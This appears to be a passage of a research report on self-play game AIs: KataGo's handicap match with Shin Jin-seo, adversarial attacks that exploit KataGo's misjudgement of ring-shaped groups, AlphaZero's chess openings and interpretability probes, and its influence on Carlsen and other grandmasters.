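The scores support him. If Shin gave up 7 points in an even game, the same number he gave up in game 3, he would lose by about 7. At this level that is a clear defeat, and a program that gains a few points in every game will win nearly all of them. He would also have no lead to give up in exchange for a simpler position. Simplifying makes sense for a player who is 18 points ahead, but in an even game it would mostly help the stronger side. Shin gave up some of the 7 points deliberately, so he might lose fewer if he played every move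 for its full value, but then he would have to handle the complications he avoided.

The time limits matter too. In Kim Hyun-dong's *Can't stop AI in Go*, Lee recalls that he lost to a program even with a two-stone handicap, and barely won when he had unlimited time and the program had 20 seconds per move. Shin had both handicap stones and a time advantage.

Three games are also a small sample. If Shin had a 10% chance of winning each game, as professionals do in their casual games against FineArt, he would win at least two of three only about 3% of the time. With a 30% chance per game, that figure would be 22%, and with an 80% chance it would be 90%. The result makes it unlikely that he is as badly outmatched under these conditions as professionals are in the online games, but it fits a wide range of higher chances.

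Morse has heard that the sponsors hope to hold a match like this every year. They may keep the two stones next time but turn on KataGo's handicap mode and let it think during the human's turn.

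## A weakness that self-play missed in KataGo

KataGo and similar programs misjudge large groups of stones that form a closed ring, an error that amateur players easily avoid. Tens of millions of self-play games did not correct it. Researchers found the weakness in 2022 by training a second program solely to beat KataGo. A human player then learned the second program's method and used it to beat several of the strongest Go programs.

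### A program trained against one opponent

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze a copy of KataGo and trained a new program, the attacker, to beat it. The attacker started from random weights, used no human games and could make only legal moves. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not copy it. In its tree search, it drew KataGo's moves from KataGo's policy prior instead of its own.

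An untrained attacker loses every game to KataGo and learns little about how to win. The researchers therefore first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it to a stronger version, and later they let KataGo search more.

The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the attacker was ahead on the official score, and won 99.9% of games. A little search was enough to stop this. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early and repeated the training, and the new attacker found the ring. Training the new attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and about one million games compared with KataGo's 57 million.

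| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this version of KataGo is stronger than any human from about 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. More search clearly helped KataGo, but the last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance.

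The attacker is itself a weak player, with a novice rank of about 17 kyu earned over more than 2,300 games on the KGS server. A single Elo rating cannot describe its strength, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and almost any amateur beats the attacker.

### How the ring trap works

Suppose KataGo plays Black. Early in the game, White places a few stones where Black can surround them. Black could capture these stones later, so it leaves them on the board and plays elsewhere. Black's surrounding stones eventually connect into a ring. White then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside, until it has white stones on both sides.

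If the ring has no safe space of its own and cannot break out, Black is now in a race to capture the stones inside before White fills the ring's last liberty. Suppose the ring has five liberties, the White stones inside have four, and the two groups share none. If it is Black's turn, Black can play one move elsewhere and still win the race. If Black plays two moves elsewhere, White captures the whole ring first, and the White stones that looked lost are safe.

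In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo, playing Black, rated its chance of winning above 90% before move 10. White began to build the inner group on move 20 and the outer wall on move 74. Until White's move 189 made the ring impossible to save, KataGo had simple ways to rescue it that even someone with a few months' experience might have found. In such games KataGo usually rates its chances above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers them only one move before the capture.

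Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network counts the ring's liberties more than once. The network's layers pass information from each point to its neighbours, and on a ring that information can travel all the way round with nothing to show that it has returned to its starting point. In the example above, a network that counted ten liberties instead of five would not treat the position as urgent.

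Wang and colleagues tested whether the closed shape matters by comparing nearly identical positions. Changing the colour of one stone broke the ring but left the best move and the safety of every group the same. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. This supports the idea that the ring itself causes the error, but it does not show that the network counts liberties twice.

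### Pelrine's games against the programs

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, Pelrine then won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on KGS at the time. Pelrine also beat it after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones. For comparison, KataGo gave Shin Jin-seo two stones in the July 2026 match.

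Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. *Human games* reports that he won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. According to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, Pelrine called the method "not completely trivial" but not very difficult to learn. The player has to build the inner group, surround the ring without provoking a defence, and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

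Pelrine, too, took up a strategy that a program found outside normal human practice. Closed rings are rare in ordinary games, and experts would call many of the attacker's early moves bad. They would be right if the opponent were human, because a person would notice the danger and save the ring. Unlike the early 3-3 invasion, which professionals can use against anyone, Pelrine's strategy is useful only against a particular kind of opponent.

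Other people have also used the ring to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and SAI. The attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. A novice-level player would normally win none. Since different teams trained these programs, the weakness is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

### Why self-play and search did not correct the error

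Suppose Black's ring is in danger in a self-play game but the network rates it as safe. Black does not defend it. White's search relies on the same value estimate, so White has no reason to attack the ring. The ring survives and Black wins. Because the result agrees with the estimate, training does not correct the error.

The random noise in training searches is unlikely to break this pattern. It may lead White to try one attacking move, but White needs a long series of them, and the value estimate does not improve for White until the capture is close. The attack stops unless White's next searches also select attacking moves. Rings are also so rare in normal play that training is unlikely to reveal the error by luck. The attacker had a different network and played against an opponent that never changed, so each successful capture reinforced the moves that led to it.

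Search can reveal the danger if its simulations reach the capture, because the rules then remove the ring from the board. Until then, the search relies on the same mistaken value estimates, so nothing directs it toward the moves that matter. Wang and colleagues tested this on ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to save a game. It chose a correct move in five of them with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

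Those positions came from an early version of the attacker, which had trained against KataGo at up to 256 visits. Later the attacker faced KataGo at up to 131,072 visits and learned to set deeper traps. KataGo's decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games where it searched less. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits for each of five positions from games it had lost with one million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

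### Training KataGo to defend itself

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings. This worked well against the original attacker, which by May 2023 won none of 400 games against a new network using 1,600 visits. But Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

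Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeated this test with later networks. The table shows how the attackers trained against each network performed.

| KataGo network | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

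Each defence in the table failed against a new variant of the attack. In February 2024 the developers added positions from the latest attacks to the training. An attacker that had won 65% of its games won only 3% against the May 2024 network, but a new attacker then won 75%. The rising win rates do not mean that KataGo's defence got worse, because the attackers also differed. At 65,536 visits, the attacker trained against the May 2024 network won 35% of games against the December 2023 network, while the attacker trained against that December network won 27%.

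Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that does not involve rings. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops it from taking a stone back. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits but was much less effective against deeper search.

The researchers next trained KataGo and an attacker against each other in turn for nine rounds. In each round KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker in most games, and it could usually still beat the earlier ones. The final attacker still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them, which limited how many rounds the team could run.

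All nine attackers used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside. A person who understands one of these traps can avoid nearly all of them, usually by capturing the inner stones in time. KataGo had to learn the variants almost one by one. A lack of examples in self-play therefore explains only part of the problem, because the network also generalised poorly from the examples it received.

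As with ladders, the network's design might be the cause. Wu had suggested that its convolutional layers, which work locally, might learn to judge whether a group is safe in a way that fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. At 65,536 visits it won two of three games against professionals, but it lost 78% of its games to an attacker trained against it. It also became more vulnerable to the original attacker as its general play improved. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, KataGo's developer confirmed that the attack on the transformer was still a ring attack.

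This makes convolutional layers an unlikely cause, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely one. They also say the problem could lie in deep learning more generally, or that a much deeper transformer might avoid it. Training on human games might not have helped, because rings are rare there too. Both teams suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which might expose errors that a program shares with its own copies. Neither team has tested this in Go.

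### KataGo in 2026 and the limits of self-play

The evidence about current networks is less precise, because it is a player's judgement rather than a measured win rate. In August 2026 Morse told Lantz that the ring trick no longer works against KataGo, because the developers have trained it on such positions. He also said that the trick played no part in Shin's wins in July. Earlier networks had also become resistant to the known attacks and then lost to new ones, so today's networks might still lose to a newly trained attacker. KataGo's recent change to transformers does not rule this out, since the earlier transformer was also vulnerable.

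Morse expects that KataGo has many other weaknesses, most of them harder for people to understand than the ring. He finds searching for them rather pointless, since the developers can train KataGo on each one, and he thinks such tricks are "not really about Go". But where KataGo's evaluations might be wrong matters to someone who wants to learn from them.

Moves found by self-play are reliable where self-play has tested them. The early 3-3 invasion has been tested thoroughly, because it comes up in a great many training games and either side can profit from a better reply. Positions that almost never arise have not been tested this way, and even a common position may be poorly tested if both sides make the same mistake in it. The ring should hardly affect the use of KataGo to evaluate professional openings, since the attacker typically needs well over a hundred moves to complete the trap.

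Strong players can sometimes find smaller errors by themselves. Morse recalls that in commentaries on his own championship games, Shin occasionally showed KataGo's recommended move and said he believed another move was correct.

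## AlphaZero's chess and what top players took from it

AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone and settled mostly on openings that human experts already trusted. Its middlegames surprised grandmasters more, because it gave up material for long-term advantages. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, credited it with changing his style. It is harder to show that other top players learned from AlphaZero itself, because similar programs soon became public.

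### Twelve human openings

To learn chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. Silver and colleagues report that it overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours. Training was this quick only because 5,000 specialised chips were producing games at once. AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions per second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish, which at that time judged positions using features that grandmasters had helped to design.

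Chess players name each square by a letter for its column (a to h from White's left) and a number for its row (1 to 8 from White's side). The most common first move, e4, advances the pawn in front of White's king two squares. The opening is called the French Defence if Black replies by moving a pawn to e6, the Caro-Kann if Black moves a pawn to c6, and the Sicilian if Black moves a pawn to c5.

AlphaZero found the twelve most popular human openings by itself and played each frequently at some stage of training. The French and the Caro-Kann were each popular for a time and then almost disappeared from its games, while the English Opening (White starts with c4) and the Queen's Gambit (White offers the c-pawn after both sides have advanced their queen's pawns) remained common.

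As with AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences, a falling frequency does not prove that the program evaluated an opening as bad. Silver and colleagues also had AlphaZero play 100 games against Stockfish from each of the twelve openings, 50 with each colour, and the results give some idea of how well it could play the openings it had dropped. The table lists AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses in six of the twelve.

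| Opening | AlphaZero as White | AlphaZero as Black |
|---|---|---|
| French Defence | 39–11–0 | 4–46–0 |
| Ruy Lopez | 27–22–1 | 6–44–0 |
| Caro-Kann Defence | 25–25–0 | 4–45–1 |
| English Opening | 20–30–0 | 8–40–2 |
| Sicilian Defence (with a later pawn to e6) | 17–31–2 | 3–40–7 |
| Queen's Gambit | 16–34–0 | 1–47–2 |

AlphaZero's best result as White came against the French, which is consistent with its having stopped playing that defence as Black. The opening may be slightly worse for Black than the alternatives, but AlphaZero lost none of its 50 games as Black with it against Stockfish. Over all twelve openings, AlphaZero won 290 games, drew 886 and lost 24, according to BusinessWorld's *Chess Piece*.

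### The matches against Stockfish

The main match in the 2017 preprint had 100 games from the normal starting position. AlphaZero won 28, 25 of them as White, and drew the other 72.

Stockfish's supporters thought the conditions unfair. Each program had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its ability to save time on easy moves for hard ones. It ran 64 parallel searches but had only one gigabyte of memory for positions it had already analysed. Tord Romstad, one of its original developers, objected to both settings and pointed out that the version, Stockfish 8, was a year old. Stockfish also played without an opening book. DeepMind released only ten of the games, all wins for AlphaZero.

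The final paper came out in *Science* about a year later, with "various clarifications", according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *AlphaZero* page, and a new match of 1,000 games. Each side now had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory and hardware like that used in the main computer chess championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. In further matches it also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book.

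AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match and 57.5% in the new one, counting a draw as half a point. Its Elo lead shrank from about 100 points to about 50. The critics were right to question the original score, although longer thinking times tend to produce more draws anyway. Stockfish 8 still lost with better equipment, so any critics who expected it to win were wrong.

### Looking for human concepts in the network

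*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examined how the network learned to evaluate positions. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik was on the team, and PNAS published the study in 2022. The researchers trained new copies of AlphaZero for a million steps each and saved the network at regular intervals.

The team defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. A simple example gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More complicated concepts, such as king safety and piece mobility, came from Stockfish 8's evaluation, and the team wrote another 116.

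AlphaZero's network processes a position in 20 blocks of layers, and each block produces 16,384 numbers, its activations. A linear probe tries to calculate the concept from a weighted sum of these:

ĉ = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant and ĉ the probe's estimate. The researchers fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero, and tested it on 30,000 other positions. For concepts with a continuous range of values they measured success by

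r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value of the concept and c̄ its average. If always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 4 and the probe's is 1, r² is 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1.

The probe has to be simple, because a more powerful one might compute the concept from the raw position, and then its success would not be evidence about AlphaZero. For the same reason, the team also fitted probes to the board input and to random numbers as controls.

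Many human concepts became easier to read from the network during training. The r² for predicting Stockfish's overall score was very low at first, began to climb after 16,000 steps and exceeded 0.75 in the middle of the network by 64,000 steps. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network looks ahead a little even without tree search.

The researchers also looked at the positions where a probe's estimate was furthest from Stockfish's score. In all 12 of these where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often during a queen exchange. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search plays out exchanges before evaluating a position.

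A successful probe does not prove that AlphaZero uses the concept because, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, the activations may encode something else that usually accompanies it. Probes also find only concepts that somebody has already defined, so researchers needed a different method to extract unfamiliar ones to teach to grandmasters.

### From piece values to openings

To get closer to what AlphaZero uses, the researchers predicted its value estimate from the difference in the number of each type of piece:

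v ≈ tanh(w · d + b)

The list d contains the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. The weights w show how much each piece contributes. By about 128,000 steps, the weights had converged towards the values beginners learn, which *How AlphaZero Learns Chess* gives as nine for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn.

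When the analysis used broader concepts instead of piece counts, material was the first to matter in AlphaZero's evaluation of positions, from about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to matter at about 32,000 steps.

The network learned openings between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps. Before that, its policy prior was spread almost evenly over White's 20 legal first moves. Then e4 became an established choice within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the training. The four replies to e4 that humans play most often started with a combined 20% of the prior, because they are four of Black's 20 legal moves, and soon had 80%. McGrath and colleagues think the network first had to learn what pieces are worth. A slightly better opening makes little difference to a player who still gives pieces away.

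Kramnik, looking only at games and before seeing the other results, reached a similar view of the order in which AlphaZero learned. He looked at three sets of 100 games, in which the versions trained for 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 steps each played the version with twice as much training. The 16,000-step version lost material in exchanges it had misjudged. The 32,000-step version counted material well but underestimated attacks on its king. The 128,000-step version was much better at judging which attacks would succeed, and it sometimes accepted sacrifices from the 64,000-step version, defended and won with the extra material.

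Kramnik also thought AlphaZero had acquired tactical skill before positional skill. A test with 20 chosen openings gave this only slight support. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in sharp openings and 343 in quiet ones.

### AlphaZero's openings and human history

Nearly all early recorded human games begin with e4, and players only gradually added other first moves, whereas AlphaZero started with every first move and narrowed its choice during training. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share or probability of each move. Entropy is easier to interpret when converted into the number of equally popular moves that would give the same figure.

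| First moves | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of equal choices |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after training, three runs | 2.76 to 3.02 | 6.8 to 8.1 |

AlphaZero's final figure is still higher than the human one, but AlphaZero trained its policy prior on games that contained deliberate randomness, so weak moves kept some probability. The higher figure therefore does not mean that it had found twice as many good first moves. The oldest human figure comes from only 135 games.

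In the Ruy Lopez opening, AlphaZero reached a human conclusion faster than people had. When White's bishop attacked the knight on c6, human players usually replied by moving a pawn to a6, which chases the bishop. In the alternative, the Berlin Defence, Black brings out the other knight and attacks White's pawn on e4. Players long thought the Berlin slightly inferior, until Kramnik championed it at the top level. One run of AlphaZero came to prefer it soon after learning the basics.

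Other runs did not. McGrath and colleagues trained the program four times from different random starting weights, and the final policy priors were as follows.

| Black's reply to the Ruy Lopez | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (Berlin) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

In theory the two replies are about equally good, so a small accident early in training could decide between them, and the program would then mostly practise the one it had chosen. A strong preference in one run therefore does not show that the other move is worse. Peter Heine Nielsen, the head of Carlsen's analysis team, came close to drawing that conclusion in *When Magnus met AlphaZero* (2019), where he could see no reason for such an aggressive program to choose the solid Berlin unless it was a good or even optimal defence.

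AlphaZero's chess departed less from human practice than AlphaGo's Go did. Go programs often played the early 3-3 invasion, which textbooks advised against, whereas the chess openings AlphaZero played most were already respectable. One likely reason is that chess players had been checking their openings with strong programs for years. According to Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, top players could no longer beat the best programs running on ordinary computers by the early 2000s. Go professionals had no comparably strong program to check their play against until 2016.

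### Three ideas in AlphaZero's games

The best-known guide to AlphaZero's style is *Game Changer* (2019), by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan. DeepMind gave them many unpublished games and ran experiments for them. Players associate AlphaZero with ideas such as advancing the rook's pawn, sacrificing material for long-term advantage and restricting enemy pieces.

This rook's pawn is usually the h-pawn. Players mostly castle on that side, which puts the king on g1 or g8 behind a row of pawns, so an h-pawn advances toward the enemy king. Attackers traditionally exchanged it to open the column for their rook. AlphaZero often pushed it to h6 and left it there. From h6 the pawn guards g7, so Black's king and pieces can't safely use that square while the pawn survives.

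Carlsen reached a typical position against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov in Stavanger, Norway, in June 2019. He had let Mamedyarov, who was playing Black, take a pawn on the queenside and used the time to advance his h-pawn to h6. Black's bishop had to retreat from g7 to the corner square h8, next to its own king, where it had very little to do. Nielsen considered Black strategically lost, even though Black was a pawn up and faced no immediate threat. But Mamedyarov drew the game, so the position was at least defensible in practice.

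The h-pawn advance predates AlphaZero. thechesscorner64, in *How AlphaZero(AZ) and top grandmasters use the h-pawn !*, names Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov as earlier players who pushed the pawn to h5, and credits AlphaZero with the further step to h6 for a lasting space advantage. Doknjas (2022), in *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)*, also describes an old idea that neural-network programs value more highly than older programs did.

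AlphaZero's long-term sacrifices are harder to explain by calculation. Most sacrifices lead to checkmate or win the material back within a few moves, and a player can check this in advance. In one of the ten published games of the first match, Stockfish's king was attacking AlphaZero's knight on h6. On move 19, AlphaZero moved a rook to the centre and let the king take the knight. This left AlphaZero a knight and a pawn behind, with no quick way to recover them. Material was level again only on move 39, when AlphaZero captured a Stockfish rook that had never left its corner. One of Stockfish's knights had stayed on its starting square until move 36.

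Nielsen writes that most experts would have thought it impossible to play like this against Stockfish. Human players had sacrificed pawns for an attack for centuries, though. Sadler compared reading AlphaZero's games to finding the lost notebooks of Alexander Alekhine, a great attacking champion of the 1920s and 1930s. Nielsen's example of AlphaZero's patience starts from the Anti-Moscow Gambit, a pawn sacrifice that was already fashionable at the 2007 world championship. AlphaZero added an early advance of the h-pawn, then slowly improved its position without hurrying to justify the sacrifice.

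Another of the ten games is an extreme example of restricting enemy pieces. AlphaZero had a pawn on h6, and on move 45 Stockfish's queen went to h8, beside its king. Four moves later AlphaZero put a rook on f6, which blocked the queen's diagonal. The queen could then move only to g7, where the pawn could take it, or to f6, where it could capture the rook and be captured in return. AlphaZero had earlier given up a rook for a knight, but Stockfish's trapped queen was worth very little. Stockfish moved other pieces for as long as it could and gave up its queen for the rook on move 56.

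Aron Nimzowitsch had already made restraining the opponent's pieces a main theme of chess teaching in the 1920s. The statistics in *Game Changer* also suggest that AlphaZero favors having more free squares around its own king than traditional programs do, even in the opening.

Carlsen applied this idea in positions AlphaZero is not known to have played. Against Levon Aronian in Zagreb in 2019, he castled on the left side, where earlier players had always castled on the right. His king looked exposed but had four free squares, while Aronian's had two. Aronian found the counterplay he needed to draw. A few months later, Carlsen made a similar choice against Fabiano Caruana, then the second-highest-rated player. Nielsen, who links Carlsen's play to AlphaZero, writes only that AlphaZero might have approved of the move against Aronian.

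Human experts already knew all three ideas, so the claim that AlphaZero went outside what human players already believed is weaker here than for the early 3-3 invasion in Go. What was new was how often and how far AlphaZero pursued them. The claim is strongest for a sacrifice that brings its return 20 moves later, because experts had doubted that it could work against a program that calculates so well.

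### What Carlsen took from AlphaZero

At a press conference in Stavanger in June 2019, Carlsen said he had become "a very different player in terms of style". He credited AlphaZero and Daniil Dubov, a Russian grandmaster known for inventive openings.

Nielsen's account shows how AlphaZero could have influenced Carlsen. When its first ten games came out in December 2017, Carlsen's team admired them but kept preparing with Stockfish, since DeepMind had not released the program. Another 200 games followed in December 2018, and *Game Changer* came out in January 2019, during a tournament in the Netherlands where many of the world's top players were competing. By June, Carlsen was pushing his h-pawn in several games.

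One of Carlsen's moves can be traced quite precisely to AlphaZero. In a line where White attacks Black's castled king, Black usually brought a knight to b4 on move 10, but AlphaZero sacrificed a pawn by advancing it to f4. *Game Changer* analysed the idea, and Carlsen played it with Black against Wesley So in Stavanger. He drew the game, an "Armageddon", which is a fast tiebreak where a draw counts as a win for Black.

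The experimenters had fixed the opening moves up to Black's ninth, which left AlphaZero in a position it evaluated as poor, and the sacrifice was its best option there. Copying the sacrifice made sense for a player who wanted to surprise an opponent in a fast game, but it was not evidence that AlphaZero would choose the opening if free to do so.

Nielsen is well informed, but he chose his examples to illustrate a story about his employer, Carlsen. They include a win against Alexander Grischuk with the h-pawn and the draws with Mamedyarov, Aronian and So. These examples can show that Carlsen used AlphaZero's ideas, but not how often he used them or whether they improved his results.

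### Measuring the change among other players

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) described AlphaZero's influence on how often top players push the h-pawn as anecdotal. In *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta examined whether players had adopted the program's ideas. Two 2023 papers that cite the study differ on how much it established. *Diversifying AI* cites it for the statement that AlphaZero has influenced the style of professionals, while *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* credits it only with raising "preliminary questions" about adoption.

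The quality of top players' moves does not show a clear effect. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million moves from the games of the 20 best players, the 20 best juniors and the 20 best seniors of each year from 1985 to 2021. They compared each move with the choice of Stockfish 16 and looked for sudden changes in the trend. The best players improved steadily over most of the period. Juniors made a large jump in the late 1990s, when strong programs and the internet became widely available. The researchers found no significant effect of neural-network programs on the best players. (Their introduction describes a marked improvement in the late 2010s, but this contradicts their abstract and their charts, in which the quality of play falls in 2020 and 2021.)

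This contrasts with Go, where professionals' moves improved soon after strong programs became public. The study's design may explain part of the difference. Bilalić and colleagues left out the first ten moves of each game because top players know them by heart, but professionals use programs most for openings, and the Go studies found the largest gains early in the game. Chess players also had less to gain because they had already trained with superhuman programs for more than a decade.

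Move quality is an indirect measure of style. If a player replaces one good plan with another, such as pushing the h-pawn instead of playing in the centre, the average quality of the moves may not change. A direct test would compare how often, before and after December 2017, top players advanced the pawn to h6, gave up material without an immediate return or left their king in the open. It would have to use the same openings in both periods, because some openings suit an h-pawn attack much better than others.

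### AlphaZero or its successors

Even a clear rise in these frequencies would not prove that players had learned from AlphaZero. The public saw only a few hundred of its games and could never use it to analyze a position. Other neural-network programs appeared at almost the same time.

| Date | What became available |
|---|---|
| December 2017 | Ten AlphaZero games |
| 2018 | Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero |
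| December 2018 | About 200 more AlphaZero games |
| January 2019 | *Game Changer* |
| September 2020 | Stockfish 12, the first Stockfish with a neural network |

By 2019 Leela was strong enough to be useful for serious training. *AlphaZero the new chess king* (University of Oslo, 2019) reports that it beat Stockfish 53.5 to 46.5 in a computer championship final that year. A grandmaster could give it any position and see the moves it rated highest. Doknjas reports that a new way of attacking the Grünfeld Defence became much more popular from 2019. In that opening, Black's bishop on g7 is a natural target for White's h-pawn. He links the change to top players' use of neural-network programs, but the timing is equally consistent with the influence of *Game Changer*.

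The Grünfeld also shows that the two influences can overlap. The 2017 preprint already showed AlphaZero's favourite setup against it, but without an explanation or further moves. *Game Changer* draws on test games that began from the opening, because Stockfish would not play it on its own. A player who saw the setup there could then study it in depth with Leela.

*Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) examines the later arrival of Stockfish 12, using 3.9 million tournament games from March 2015 to November 2023. Draws are more common between stronger players, so a rising share of draws can indicate better play. The share stayed at about 24% from 2015 until the pandemic interrupted tournaments in early 2020, and was about 28% when regular play resumed. The rise was about as large when the same two players met again with the same colours.

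Elo ratings could not have shown such an improvement, because they measure players only against one another and don't change if everyone improves equally. Judged by draws, a player rated 2000 after the pandemic performed like one rated 2144 before it, and a player rated 1700 like one rated 1906.

If Stockfish 12 caused this, it had a broader effect on results than AlphaZero's games and Leela, which did not visibly change the share of draws before 2020. But the pandemic is an obvious alternative explanation. Many people spent those 18 months studying and playing online, and their ratings lagged behind their skill because there were few tournaments. Ben-Moshe and Genesove did not observe moves, preparation or the use of programs. The median rating in their sample was also below 2000, far below the elite, so the study cannot show what grandmasters learned or where they learned it.

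There is good evidence that AlphaZero directly influenced Carlsen. He said so, his analyst described how it happened, and at least one unusual move he played came from a published AlphaZero game. For other top players, Leela is at least as plausible an influence, because they could analyse positions with it every day. The distinction between the two programs matters less for this report's wider subject, since Leela also learned by self-play with AlphaZero's method. Stockfish is a different kind of program, but its developers have trained later versions partly on Leela's data, so players who use those versions also get some ideas that came from self-play.

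Players did not all benefit equally from these programs. *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (2022) cites a player who had learned a great deal from neural-network programs and thought that some others had used them wrongly and gained nothing. Some also suspect that learning from the same programs makes players more alike. In a survey of chess experts for *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60% agreed that heavy reliance on AI had reduced the differences in style between players. The survey records only opinions, and chess still has no equivalent of the Go study that counted corner patterns before and after the programs arrived.

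## Teaching grandmasters concepts extracted from AlphaZero

Carlsen learned from AlphaZero what he and his analysts could see in its published games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead searched the network's activations directly for ideas that human games seemed to lack, then showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four then agreed with AlphaZero more often in new positions. With so few players and no control group, the study cannot show how much of this came from learning the ideas.

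The study first appeared in 2023 as a preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, which gives more detail about the method and the players' comments. The scores below come from the published version. McGrath and colleagues had searched AlphaZero for concepts that people had already defined, such as king safety. Schut's team had no definitions to start from, so it needed another way to decide which directions in the activations were meaningful.

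### From a search tree to a concept vector

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task. They represent each concept as a concept vector, which has one weight for each activation in a layer of the network. The concept's score for a position is the weighted sum of the activations, as in a linear probe. The method can find only concepts that the network represents linearly.

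The team started with positions from AlphaZero's own games in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, had different top moves before search. A 75-point lead means scoring about 61%, so both versions were strong, and the differences between their moves pointed to things AlphaZero had learned late in training. The preprint lists 1,308 games and 3,974 positions.

AlphaZero's tree search produces one line of play that it rates best from each position and many that it rejects. The researchers compared the best line with rejected lines that had a lower value estimate or fewer visits. They ignored nearly equal pairs, since the choice between them could be arbitrary. The preprint sets the minimum gap at 0.20 for the value estimate and 10% for visits.

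To find a vector v, they solved this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every depth t

z⁺ₜ stands for the activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ those after t moves of the rejected line. The constraint requires the concept's score to be at least as high on the chosen line as on the rejected line at every step. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and minimising it pushes most weights to zero. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall.

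For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also added constraints from rejected lines that branch off one or more moves later, so that fewer vectors would fit by chance.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, with these values:

| Depth | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
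| 2 | (4, 3) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |

Taken literally, the constraints allow a vector of zeros, which also has the smallest possible sum, so they need a margin. The example uses 1. With v = (a, b), the constraints become 2a − b ≥ 1 and 2a + b ≥ 1. Adding them gives 4a ≥ 2, so a is at least 0.5, and the solution with the smallest sum is v = (0.5, 0). The chosen line then scores 1.5 against 0.5 at the first depth and 2 against 1 at the second. The second activation gets no weight because it is lower on the chosen line at one depth and higher at the other.

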